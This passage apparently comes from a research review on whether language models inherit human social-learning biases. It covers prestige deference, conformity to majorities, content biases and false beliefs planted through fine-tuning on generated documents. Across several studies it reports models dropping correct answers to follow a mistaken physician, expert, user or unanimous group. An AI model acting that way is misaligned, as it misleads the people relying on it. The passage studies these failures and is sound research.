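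The gap disappeared when the tags were unrelated to reliability and grew as they became more informative. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. Its training text contained answers that contradicted those false definitions, so the source's reputation outweighed direct evidence. This is the closest of these results to a harmful prestige bias, and the model developed it without any human deference to copy.

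Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no settled explanation for the effect. They suggest that after the first stage, learning a reliable definition and learning the answers that follow from it change the model's parameters in similar directions, so learning one helps with the other. They measured this similarity but could not show that it causes the effect. The explanation also fits badly with one result: when asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that carried a completely new tag than with those that carried the reliable one. The effect only became noticeable in models with at least a billion parameters. All the data were artificial, and the researchers say they have yet to reproduce the effect with the kind of text that real models learn from.

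Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested cues that already appear in models' ordinary training text. They invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each in two styles. After training on both, Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, gave the newspaper-style version a higher probability than the novel-style version in 64% of test statements. It favored newspapers over social media in 61% of statements, and correct spelling over poor spelling in about 60%. The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test statements themselves read like a novel, so the model was not just favoring the biography whose style matched the test statement.

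Li and colleagues then added biographies in a neutral style that backed one side or the other. When both sides had equal backing, the preference for newspapers vanished. When nine neutral biographies backed the novel's version for every one that backed the newspaper's, the preference reversed. Learned reliability predicts these results, but imitated deference does not, because the added text didn't show anyone losing trust in newspapers. The results also make the two biases harder to tell apart. During training, the model came to favor a kind of source because that source agreed with the majority, so an apparent prestige bias may come from majority agreement.

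### When training ignores the source

In other experiments, sources made little difference. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 40,000 generated documents that presented a false claim as fact, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model came to believe most such claims, in the sense that it used them in later tasks and defended them when challenged. In one comparison, the researchers rewrote the documents to cite either famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none. All three versions worked equally well. Only replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect, and only on some tests.

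These findings need not contradict those of Li and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed, so the model never had to choose between sources during this training. A cue that determines which of two rival claims a model accepts may make no difference when 40,000 documents repeat the same claim.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them treat the claim as true. In informal follow-up experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, a user called gabeorosan found that plainly stating that the document was false mostly had no effect, but models absorbed the claim significantly less if the text attributed it to a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny it. The user guessed that these framings are more like ordinary text. If so, a source label affects learning mainly when similar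 labels were informative in earlier training.

Ordinary training text often lacks such labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones, points out that models learn from a mass of documents without being told where each came from. They therefore have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. That may be why newspaper prose had an advantage in Li and colleagues' experiment even though no newspaper was named.

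Some researchers have added source information back to the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web address before its text for the first 90% of training. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that this helps mainly by showing the model which documents come from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Labelling documents with a quality score did not noticeably speed up training, perhaps because the text already reveals its quality. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping source information in news text during training has a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of adding it to the prompt.

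So knowing the source helps a model predict text, which is the first condition for learned reliability. That isn't enough, because a model can use a newspaper's web address to predict what the newspaper will print without giving its claims extra weight. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) found patterns inside models that distinguish text people consider trustworthy from text they don't, and concludes that models learn these patterns during pretraining, the text-prediction stage. But such patterns may have no effect on a model's answers.

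### A precedent from content biases

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) came closest to testing inheritance directly, in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. They asked a January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten a story, then fed each summary back to be shortened again, as in the game of telephone, for three rounds in all. They did this five times for each story. The stories came from five earlier studies in which people had retold them, so the researchers knew which details people tend to keep.

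ChatGPT kept the same kinds of detail in all five experiments:

- In a story about a married couple, it kept more of what fitted gender stereotypes, such as the wife cooking for her husband's boss, than of what didn't, such as the wife going out for drinks.
- In a story about a flight to Australia, it kept more bad events than good ones. It also tended to resolve ambiguous details negatively. For example, a man "taking" an old woman's bag could be a thief or a helper.
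- It kept social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, better than the student's oversleeping or the weather.
- From a report on running shoes, it kept warnings about sprained ankles and dropped complaints about smell and neutral facts.
- From two invented creation myths, it preferentially kept negative events, social information and biological oddities, such as hairs that turn into spiders.

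Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute such biases in people mostly to evolved psychology, which a language model doesn't have. They argue that the model got them from its training text. People have retold stories for generations and kept the parts that appeal to them, so the surviving text is full of threats, gossip and stereotypes, and a model trained on it reproduces the pattern.

Models could plausibly pick up these biases by learning to predict human text, but similar output does not prove it. A request to shorten a story favours the details that the plot depends on, and an affair with a professor matters more to a plot than the weather does. A summariser with no bias towards gossip might therefore keep the affair too. Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought the prompt alone was unlikely to produce the biases, but they did not test other wordings. Post-training is another possible source, since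 people had rated ChatGPT's answers before its release and may have preferred livelier summaries. Comparing ChatGPT with a base model would help to separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining.

ChatGPT's resemblance to people was also incomplete. In the original study of stereotypes, people at first kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotype, and favored stereotypical details only in later retellings. ChatGPT favored stereotypical details from the first summary. It also kept gossip better than other social information, whereas people had kept both equally well. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that these differences reflect different mechanisms.

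To inherit prestige and conformity biases, a model would have to learn more than it does for content biases. It can pick up a bias toward threatening stories just because they are common in its training text. But to pick up a rule such as "believe the professor", it would have to learn the relation between a source and a claim. The human study that supplied the creation myths examined both prestige and content, but the ChatGPT experiment tested only content.

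Better evidence of inheritance would come from changing the training text and seeing whether the bias changes with it. Li and colleagues reversed the preference for newspapers this way, but only by fine-tuning an already pretrained model. They did not run the equivalent experiment on pretraining because it would have taken too much compute.

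## Do language models give more weight to high-status sources?

A simple test can reveal a model's preference for certain sources, however the preference arose. A researcher asks a question, adds that a professor thinks the answer is B, and then replaces the professor with a high-school student. Only the source label changes, so it must be responsible for any shift in the model's answers. Researchers measure the shift as a change in accuracy or in how often the model gives the source's answer.

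In most tests of this kind, the higher-ranked source influences the model more. But labels such as "physician" and "professor" also indicate what a person knows, so a model that follows them is not necessarily showing a prestige bias.

### Early results

Early work found mixed evidence of such deference. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages on controversial questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph arguing yes and one arguing no, asked for a one-word answer, and counted how often the model agreed with each paragraph. They also had another model rewrite some paragraphs to add scientific references or sound more objective, which people tend to find credible. These changes had no effect or made the model slightly less likely to agree with a paragraph, compared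 with adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made the model agree with a paragraph more often.

Wan and colleagues did not show the models the pages' web addresses, so the experiment tested how a text is written more than who wrote it. Another early study, *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023), reached a different result even on style. Bian and colleagues gave ChatGPT and two smaller models false statements, for example that water is toxic, written as a tweet, a blog post, a news report or a research paper. The models got more questions wrong when the format was more authoritative. The two studies' results may differ partly because Bian and colleagues' models saw only one text, whereas Wan and colleagues' models always saw conflicting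 paragraphs.

### Four ranks of endorser

Later experiments labeled the source's status explicitly. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 openly available models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from four datasets: one of algebra problems, one of law exams and two of medical exams. Each question came in nine versions. One had no endorsement, and in the other eight, a person of one of four ranks endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one without giving reasons.

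The pattern is clearest for a version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion parameters. It answered 54.3% of the questions in MedQA, a set drawn from medical licensing exams, correctly on its own. Endorsements changed its accuracy by these numbers of percentage points:

| Endorser | Backs the right answer | Backs a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
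| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell from 54% to 19%, while a first-year student's wrong endorsement hardly affected it. The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident, with its probability concentrated on fewer options.

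Accuracy fell by 12.7 points when a first-year student backed the *right* answer. It also fell for two of Google's Gemma models, which did slightly better when the student was wrong, as if a student's support counted against an answer. Perhaps teaching materials often quote a student's answer to correct it. If so, the models could have learned this pattern from human text, but Mammen and colleagues did not test for it.

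Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason are about as susceptible as others. Their method can't establish this, because they read each answer directly from the probabilities of the option letters. This skipped the written reasoning that the four reasoning models were trained to produce before answering.

Some models also scored close to chance without any endorsement, which makes their shifts hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B, for example, got 25.7% of the four-option MedQA questions right, when guessing would give 25%. Its accuracy rose by 22 points when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. Ruling out that answer and guessing among the other three would raise accuracy only to 33%, so the endorsement must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the model more likely to reply with a single letter.

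*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague, supports this suspicion. It used a prompt that told models to reply with only a letter. Without endorsements, Llama-3.1-8B and two other models scored roughly 60% on MedQA, whereas Llama had scored 31% in the first study. When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, Llama's accuracy fell to 15% and the other two models' to 29% and 34%. The effect again weakened with each step down in rank, so the ranking held under a better prompt. But the size of the effect is sensitive to details of wording, since the same kind of endorsement had lowered Llama's accuracy by only 4.5 points in the first study.

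Joswin and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step, which helped in only some cases. In one example, Gemma correctly worked out that a patient with untreated diabetes would have low bicarbonate in the urine, but then chose the physician's option, which listed high bicarbonate.

### Looking for deference inside the models

Mammen and colleagues also looked for the source of this effect in the models' activations, the numbers a model calculates at each layer as it processes text. They wrote correct answers to about 30 questions per subject in several styles, without identifying the supposed writers. For example, the professor-style answer describes CRISPR as a genome-editing technology derived from a bacterial immune system, while the high-school-student version says it lets scientists "edit" genes, rather like find-and-replace in a word processor. The researchers averaged the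 activations for each style and subtracted the student's average from the professor's. This gave them a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Subtracting the vector made models less likely to follow a mistaken physician and brought their accuracy back towards its usual level. Adding it made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. So a vector built only from writing style changed how models responded to job titles. Text prediction could plausibly create this link, because job titles and writing style tend to go together in human text. But the two styles also differed in precision and detail, so the vector may capture the quality of an answer as well as the apparent rank of its author.

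The follow-up gives some reason to doubt that models have a general setting for deference. Joswin and colleagues built vectors from the labels themselves, by recording how a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer changed a model's activations on each question. Adding a question's own vector when the model was asked that question without the endorsement reproduced 63–82% of the switches to the physician's answer. The average of these vectors reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They conclude that the effect of authority depends on the content of each question.

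The results don't directly contradict each other, because Mammen and colleagues reduced existing deference by changing a model's middle layers, while Joswin and colleagues tried to create deference at a single later layer. A vector made from one question also contains information about which option the physician chose, so its success on that question is unsurprising. It is still unclear whether models have a common internal signal for authority.

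### Experts, friends and other models

Both studies used a single endorser. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the number of advisers as well as their status. They gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets: BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgement). In each prompt, one, three, five or nine advisers all gave the same answer. The advisers were labelled as friends of the user, domain experts or other language models. Their advice was right half the time regardless of label, so it contained no information about the correct answer.

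Experts had much more influence than other advisers, and larger groups had more influence than smaller ones. The table shows how often the models gave the same answer as nine wrong advisers. The last column gives the range of the four models' error rates without advice, because a model that would have answered wrongly anyway will appear to follow a wrong group.

| Dataset | Nine experts | Nine other models | Error rate without advice |
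|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10–12% |
| StrategyQA | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4–11% |
| ETHICS | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13–38% |

On BoolQ, nine other models raised the usual error rate by only about 5 percentage points, whereas nine experts raised it by about 25. The ETHICS figures need more caution, because a moral judgement there is "wrong" if it differs from the dataset's label.

Nine friends had almost the same effect as nine language models, differing by at most 2 points on any dataset, so the influence of experts does not come simply from their being human. Bajaj and Tiganj did not include language models labelled as experts, so their experiment cannot show whether an expert label would increase an AI source's influence as much as a human's.

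In a second experiment, the models saw one person and one other language model disagree. They seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. On BoolQ, they did so in 7.1% of cases when the person was an expert and 4.1% when the person was a friend. When they did change, the direction depended largely on how the person was labelled. When the person was an expert, 91% of changes on BoolQ, 95% on StrategyQA and 81% on ETHICS were towards the person. When the person was a friend, the figures were only 40%, 38% and 28%, so the models more often moved towards the other language model.

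Advice can also affect a model without changing its answer. Bajaj and Tiganj had access to the probabilities that one model, Llama 3.3 70B, gave to "yes" and "no". On BoolQ, when nine experts gave the wrong answer, the average shift was equivalent to multiplying the odds of that answer by about 2,900. The factor was about 40 when the wrong answer came from nine other models and about 10 when it came from nine friends. Llama often kept its original answer because it had started out almost certain.

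Stronger models also respond to expertise. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer to questions that a model had answered correctly. The models adopted the wrong answer far more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. When the user and another source backed different wrong answers and a model changed its answer, it more often chose the one backed by the source that seemed more trustworthy.

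Shapira and colleagues told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answer. The user's false claim had about as much influence as before, which makes flattery an unlikely explanation for the deference.

Models differ greatly in how much they defer to any source. In a comparison where half the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from trustworthy sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%, respectively.

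*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that users' stated expertise had almost no effect on how often models agreed with them. The study tested seven models of around 7 billion parameters on questions where the user backed a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. Whether users called themselves beginners or, for example, professors changed the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. The models' activations for beginners and advanced users also largely overlapped.

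Prompt order may explain some of this disagreement. Wang and colleagues put the user's opinion before the question, while Mammen and colleagues put the endorsement after it. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that moving an authority's claim from the start of the prompt to the end increased deference in all five models tested. But the largest increase was 9.9 points, much smaller than the effect of a physician's label on DeepSeek-R1. Another possible explanation is that the experts in Wang and colleagues' prompts were users describing themselves. A model might give less weight to a title users claim for themselves than to one the prompt reports about a third party.

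### Skill or standing?

The labels "physician" and "domain expert" are competence cues, because a physician is likely to know more about medicine than a first-year student and a domain expert knows the domain by definition. Shapira and colleagues tested a purer competence cue by giving a source no title and stating only what percentage of earlier questions it had answered correctly. The higher the percentage, the more often models adopted the source's wrong answer. In people, this would be success bias rather than prestige bias.

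Far fewer experiments have used labels that indicate status but are weak evidence of skill, such as fame, a large following or expertise in an unrelated field. Their results are mixed.

Bian and colleagues varied how many Twitter followers an opinion's author had, from 10 to 10 million. This had no significant effect on the opinions that the three models expressed. But when asked how willing they would be to share a post, all three were more willing if its author had more followers. A model could therefore help to spread a popular person's claim without adopting it. Describing a celebrity or other source as "respected" did not make it more persuasive, but ChatGPT and one of the smaller models gave less weight to disreputable sources, such as a "notorious" celebrity.

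Schuster and colleagues found a clearer preference for popularity when sources contradicted each other. All the models they tested tended to side with the newspaper with the larger circulation or the social media account with more followers. A direct choice between two sources may reveal a preference too weak to detect with only one. However, circulation may reflect reliability as well as status, since a large newspaper may also employ more fact-checkers.

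Institutional rank also matters in some tasks, although these involve recommendations and decisions about people more than factual claims. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) found that eight models changed 39.2% of their recommendations when only the information about a paper's prestige changed. The place of publication mattered more than the authors' institutions. Place of publication is partly evidence of quality, since selective journals reject weak papers, and the models could not see the full text to judge it themselves. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prestigious institutions also affected models' judgements in areas such as hiring and credit, but the national origin of a person's name had no detectable effect.

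The experiment closest to the original idea of prestige gave models evidence that other people had deferred to someone. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were attending a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave each model a preference and a record of earlier meetings in which one participant spoke first, several others agreed, and the group adopted that participant's proposal. Four of the six models were more likely to change their vote when this participant said they preferred the other fruit than when someone who wasn't in the record said so.

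Neither fruit is correct, so the influential participant has no obvious advantage in skill. This looks like prestige bias, since agreement from others is what Jiménez and Mesoudi call a second-order cue. But familiarity may also have contributed, because the prompt repeated the influential participant's name but not the other speaker's. The record also showed that this participant's proposals won, which might suggest good judgement or help to predict the coming vote. Bito and colleagues turned random sampling off for three of the models and almost off for two others, so the 120 runs of each prompt provide much less evidence than 120 separate scenarios would.

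Bito and colleagues then tested whether influence could spread through an irrelevant feature, shirt color. A different person now spoke, wearing either green, like the influential participant, or yellow. Three models changed their vote more often for the speaker in green, one did the opposite, and two never changed it. Favoring the speaker in green resembles copying a great hunter's lucky charm along with the hunter's technique, but the result is tentative because only three of the six models did so.

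Another good test would be whether models defer to experts from the wrong field. The closest study is *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026), which used three small models and questions from 20 professions. Fuentes and Mueller built a vector from sentences in which users described themselves as experts or novices, and used it to score how expert a user appeared in the model's activations. For nearly every profession, users scored higher if they said they worked in the relevant field than if they named an unrelated job. The activations therefore contained some information about whether a user's expertise fitted the question. But the study did not test whether the models adopted users' claims.

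None of these experiments compares how much a model trusts a celebrated physicist and an unknown dietitian on a question about diet. That comparison would show whether models carry prestige over from one subject to another. People did so to some extent in Brand and colleagues' quiz when they had no better information.

### When authority counts against a source

So far, higher status has mostly increased a source's influence or left it unchanged. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, found cases where it reduced that influence. Lee tested whether authority has a fixed effect, which would mean that a given piece of evidence always pushes a judgement in the same direction, whoever holds it.

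In one disaster scenario, six recent models had to give the last sleeping bag to either Alex, who had a stiff hand, or Riley, whose ear was ringing. Lee varied whether Alex was a surgeon and Riley a nurse, and whether Alex had a medical report, and ran each version 200 times. The table shows how often two of the models chose Alex.

| Model and occupations | Alex has no report | Alex has a report |
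|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no occupations | 198 | 200 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, surgeon and nurse | 33 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no occupations | 161 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, surgeon and nurse | 197 | 139 |

Llama was less likely to give Alex the sleeping bag when Alex was labeled a surgeon, and even less likely when a medical report was added. Lee suggests that a nurse may seem more useful in a disaster than a surgeon with an injured hand. The surgeon label made Claude more likely to choose Alex. When no occupations were given, the report led Claude to refuse to choose in 194 of 200 runs. In both models, the combined effect of occupation and report differed from the sum of their separate effects. Lee found no such difference in three other models and could not test the sixth because it chose Alex every time.

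In another scenario, a professor and a student each accused the other of striking first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, while the other claimed a broken foot but had no documents. Lee counted how often a model gave protective advice only to the person with the report.

| Model | Student has the report | Professor has the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 130 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 144 | 44 |
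| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 95 |

Three models gave this one-sided protection less often when the professor had the report, and Claude gave it more often. The other two almost always gave protective advice to both people. The same person always had both the report and the visible bruise, so Lee's design cannot separate their effects. But the report and the bruise stayed the same when the roles were swapped, so the differences between the columns come from the roles.

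These scenarios are about who deserves help, not whose answer is correct. A professor's title may suggest knowledge, but in a dispute with a student it also suggests power. Human writing contains many stories in which the powerful person is at fault, and developers may train models to protect vulnerable people. Either could produce Lee's results without affecting how much weight the same models give a professor's answer to an exam question.

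## Do language models follow majorities more than in proportion to their size?

Language models also respond to how many sources give an answer. Most experiments use a unanimous group, as in Asch's line experiments, so they can reveal conformity but not conformist transmission. The few studies that split the group found that several models chose the majority's answer more often than the majority's size would predict, mainly when they had no strong preference of their own.

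### Asch's experiment as a prompt

Asch tested conformity in people by having accomplices answer before the real participant. A researcher can run a similar test on a language model by writing other participants' answers into the prompt and asking the model to answer last. The difference between this answer and the one the model gives alone shows how much the group influenced it.

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, used this method in BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from a collection of hard reasoning problems. Each model answered alone, and then with six other participants under four protocols:

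- *Correct Guidance*: all six give the right answer before the model replies.
- *Wrong Guidance*: all six give the same wrong answer.
- *Trust*: the six are right in several earlier rounds, then all give the same wrong answer.
- *Doubt*: the six are wrong in the earlier rounds, then all give the right answer.

Weng and colleagues tested 11 models without telling them which earlier answers were right. For each protocol, they calculated a conformity rate, the share of questions that a model answered correctly alone but wrongly under the protocol. For Correct Guidance, the rate is instead the share of wrong answers that became right.

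| Model | Correct Guidance | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

The small Qwen model copied the group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong. The larger models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Part of that gap is probably due to the measure, since the rate for Correct Guidance covers only questions the model had got wrong alone, where its confidence was presumably lower.

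Across the largest models of five families, the average rate was 23.5% under Wrong Guidance, 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Under Doubt, the group was right and the model rejected its answer, which looks more like distrust of people with a poor record than conformity in the usual sense. Longer histories strengthened both effects. For example, Llama 3 70B's rate under Trust rose from 33.9% after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

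### Asking the same question a hundred times

A conformity rate does not show how close a model already was to giving the group's answer. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) measured this by asking six recent models each question 100 times. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

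The models filled in a missing word in each of ten sentences. One sentence needed an adjective for the destruction of a rainforest that went ahead despite protests, and GPT-6 Luna most often chose "relentless". Rajasekaran and Vasileiou counted a word as preferred if a model wrote it in at least 5% of runs. They then had another model suggest words that the tested model had never written, some close in meaning to its top word and others further away.

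In the main test, each model chose among two of these words and two fillers. It chose 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the same word. The group's word was always the one of the pair that the model chose less often alone. The table shows how much more often the models chose the group's word with ten other participants.

| Pair of words | Average shift |
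|---|---|
| Top word and another preferred word | 49 points |
| Top word and an unwritten word close in meaning | 30 points |
| Top word and an unwritten word moderately close in meaning | 24 points |
| Top word and an unwritten word distant in meaning | 0 points |
| Two unwritten words, one close and one moderately close | 43 points |

All six models conformed. When both words were preferred, a single participant produced a shift of 22 points. The shifts grew as the number of participants rose to five and barely changed between five and ten, similar to the plateau Asch found in people. With ten participants and two preferred words, Gemini 3.8 Flash shifted the most, by 73 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 the least, by 33.

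Rajasekaran and Vasileiou conclude that models conform most when the group's answer resembles their own. But how evenly balanced the model was to begin with may matter just as much. The models had never written either word in the last row of the table, yet they shifted by almost as much as they did between two preferred words. The same influence changes an undecided model's answers more. If a group multiplies the odds of its answer by ten, an answer with a 30% chance rises to 81%, while one with a 1% chance rises only to 9%. An answer with a 0.01% chance would rise to 0.1%, which 100 runs would probably miss. So the zero for distant words doesn't prove that the group had no influence.

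### The number and standing of sources

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) showed pictures to 12 openly available models and asked which of two lines matched a third. They set similar tasks with colored squares and boxes of dots. They used only images that a model got right every time when it answered alone. They then included the wrong answers of up to ten other participants in the prompt.

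In most models, the probability of a wrong answer kept rising as the group grew, and in some it came close to 100%. In a few large models, it levelled off at three or four participants, as it does in people.

Bellina and colleagues tested social impact theory, in which a group's influence depends on the number of sources, their strength (including authority and expertise) and their closeness to the person they influence. To vary strength, they replaced the word "participants" with "scientists", "judges", "policemen", "kids" or "chatbots". Sources with more authority increased conformity by about 15% on average, while children and chatbots reduced it.

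Judges and police officers have no special skill at matching colors, so their results are better evidence that language models respond to general standing than most of the experiments with physicians. The result for children is less clear, because a child might be worse at the task. Token copying can't explain the differences between labels, because the prompt repeated the wrong answer equally often under each one.

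Bellina and colleagues also found that the model conformed more to participants who seemed closer to it, though closeness has no bearing on which colors match. They told the model that it had a certain nationality or ethnicity, or belonged to a group named with an arbitrary letter. It conformed more when the other participants shared this identity, by almost 60% in some cases. It conformed less, by up to about 30%, when they were supposedly far away or had answered long before.

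### Informational and normative conformity

In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. In informational conformity, people treat others' answers as evidence about what is correct. In normative conformity, they go along with others to be accepted or avoid disapproval, and may privately disagree. Boyd and Richerson's conformist transmission is a way of acquiring beliefs, so it is closer to informational conformity.

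Bito and colleagues tried to separate the two with their vote between a banana and an apple, where other people's preferences give little evidence about which to choose. They told each model that others preferred the fruit it had not favored, and changed one statement at a time.

| Statement in the prompt | Compared with | Models that conformed more |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will see how you voted | The ballot is secret | 4 of 6 |
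| Your vote will count in your performance review | It will not | 5 of 6 |
| You will keep working with these people | You will not see them again | 4 of 6 |
| The others have checked the room's wall color and lighting | They have not | 5 of 6 |

The first three statements add social pressure without adding evidence about the fruit, so Bito and colleagues treat their effects as normative conformity. The last adds a reason to think that the others know better. Different kinds of pressure affected different models. GPT-5.1, for example, hardly reacted to a public ballot but reacted strongly to a performance review. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed. The 70-billion-parameter version already followed the group every time in a public ballot, so the statement about future work could not increase its conformity.

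Bellina and colleagues found a similar effect on tasks with a correct answer. Most of their models gave the group's wrong answer more often when the prompt said that other participants would see their reply. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports on eight models whose prompts gave them the goal of fitting in during group conversations. Removing that goal reduced conformity by 14 points on average but did not eliminate it. Removing a statement that the others seemed supportive reduced conformity by only 3 points. The models apparently responded mainly to what the others said in the conversation.

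A model can show these effects without wanting acceptance. In human writing, people probably go along with their colleagues more often when a vote is public or their boss is watching. A model that has learned to predict such scenes could imitate this deference when a prompt describes a similar scene.

Bito and colleagues also looked for a difference between normative and informational conformity inside Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted its activations for a secret ballot from those for a public one, and its activations for uninformed participants from those for informed ones. The two vectors pointed in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers and became much more alike in the last five, where the model forms its output. Bito and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of conformity may work differently inside the model even though they produce the same vote.

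This evidence is weak because the two comparisons also differ in topic. One is about ballots and the other is about walls and lighting, so their activations would probably differ even if neither statement affected the vote. Testing several wordings of each kind of pressure would help separate the effect of the pressure from that of the topic.

### How to test for conformist transmission

In almost all the results so far, the group was unanimous. A model that copied without bias would give a unanimous group's answer 100% of the time, so Qwen2 7B did not follow the group more than proportionally even when it abandoned 95% of its correct answers. Boyd and Richerson's question is about divided groups, for example whether a model adopts an answer more than 60% of the time when 60% of the sources give it.

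To find out, a researcher would vary an answer's share of the sources from 0 to 100%, ask the model many times at each level, and compare the response curve with the diagonal. Several precautions would make the result easier to interpret:

- Measure what the model prefers when it sees no sources, or use options between which it has no preference.
- Change the share while keeping the number of sources fixed, then repeat with groups of other sizes.
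- State the number of supporters instead of listing every answer, so that a popular answer does not also appear more often in the prompt.
- Use a temperature of 1, because lower settings exaggerate whichever answer is more likely.

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a design with some of these precautions. The prompt tells a small model, Mistral 7B, how many of the peers it follows support a social media post, and asks whether to share it. The model answers 200 times for each combination of supporter count and peer count, which separates the effect of the number of supporters from that of their proportion. However, the temperature is 0.3. At that setting, a model whose underlying probability of sharing exactly equaled the proportion of supporters would share a post with 60% support 79% of the time.

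### Response curves for arbitrary choices

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured full response curves for ten models. Each prompt listed the other group members under random names, with the opinion each supported, and asked the model which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were just the letters "k" and "z", which the researchers kept swapping to cancel out any preference for one of them.

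In groups of 50, nine of the ten models fitted the same S-shaped formula:

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

P is the probability of choosing an option, and m is the option's lead, which is its share of the group minus its rival's share. If 60% support it, m is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, equals the slope of the response curve at an even split, so the curve is steeper than the diagonal there if β is above 1. Henrich and Boyd's rule has a slope of 1.5 at an even split when at full strength (D = 1).

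De Marzo and colleagues also estimated the largest group in which each model could reliably reach agreement. In their theory, β at that size is about half the natural logarithm of the number of members. Working backwards from their estimates gives these approximate probabilities:

| Copier and group size | β | Option with 60% support | Option with 80% support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased copying | – | 60% | 80% |
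| Henrich and Boyd's rule, D = 1 | – | 65% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B, 30 members | 1.7 | 66% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, 80 members | 2.2 | 71% | 93% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 1,000 members | 3.5 | 80% | 98% |

By this measure, all three models were about as conformist as the strongest version of Henrich and Boyd's rule, or more so. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was higher than GPT-4 Turbo's in groups of 1,000. Less capable models had flatter curves. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the one model that did not fit the formula, leaned slightly against small majorities. For most models, the majority force weakened as groups grew.

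The low temperature probably doesn't explain this result. De Marzo and colleagues used 0.2, which could by itself turn a proportional 60% into 88%, but they found nearly the same curves at 0.6 and 1.0. The similarity also suggests that the models gave almost all the probability to one answer on each prompt. If so, the smooth curve reflects differences between prompts, such as the order of the names, more than randomness in the answers to any one prompt.

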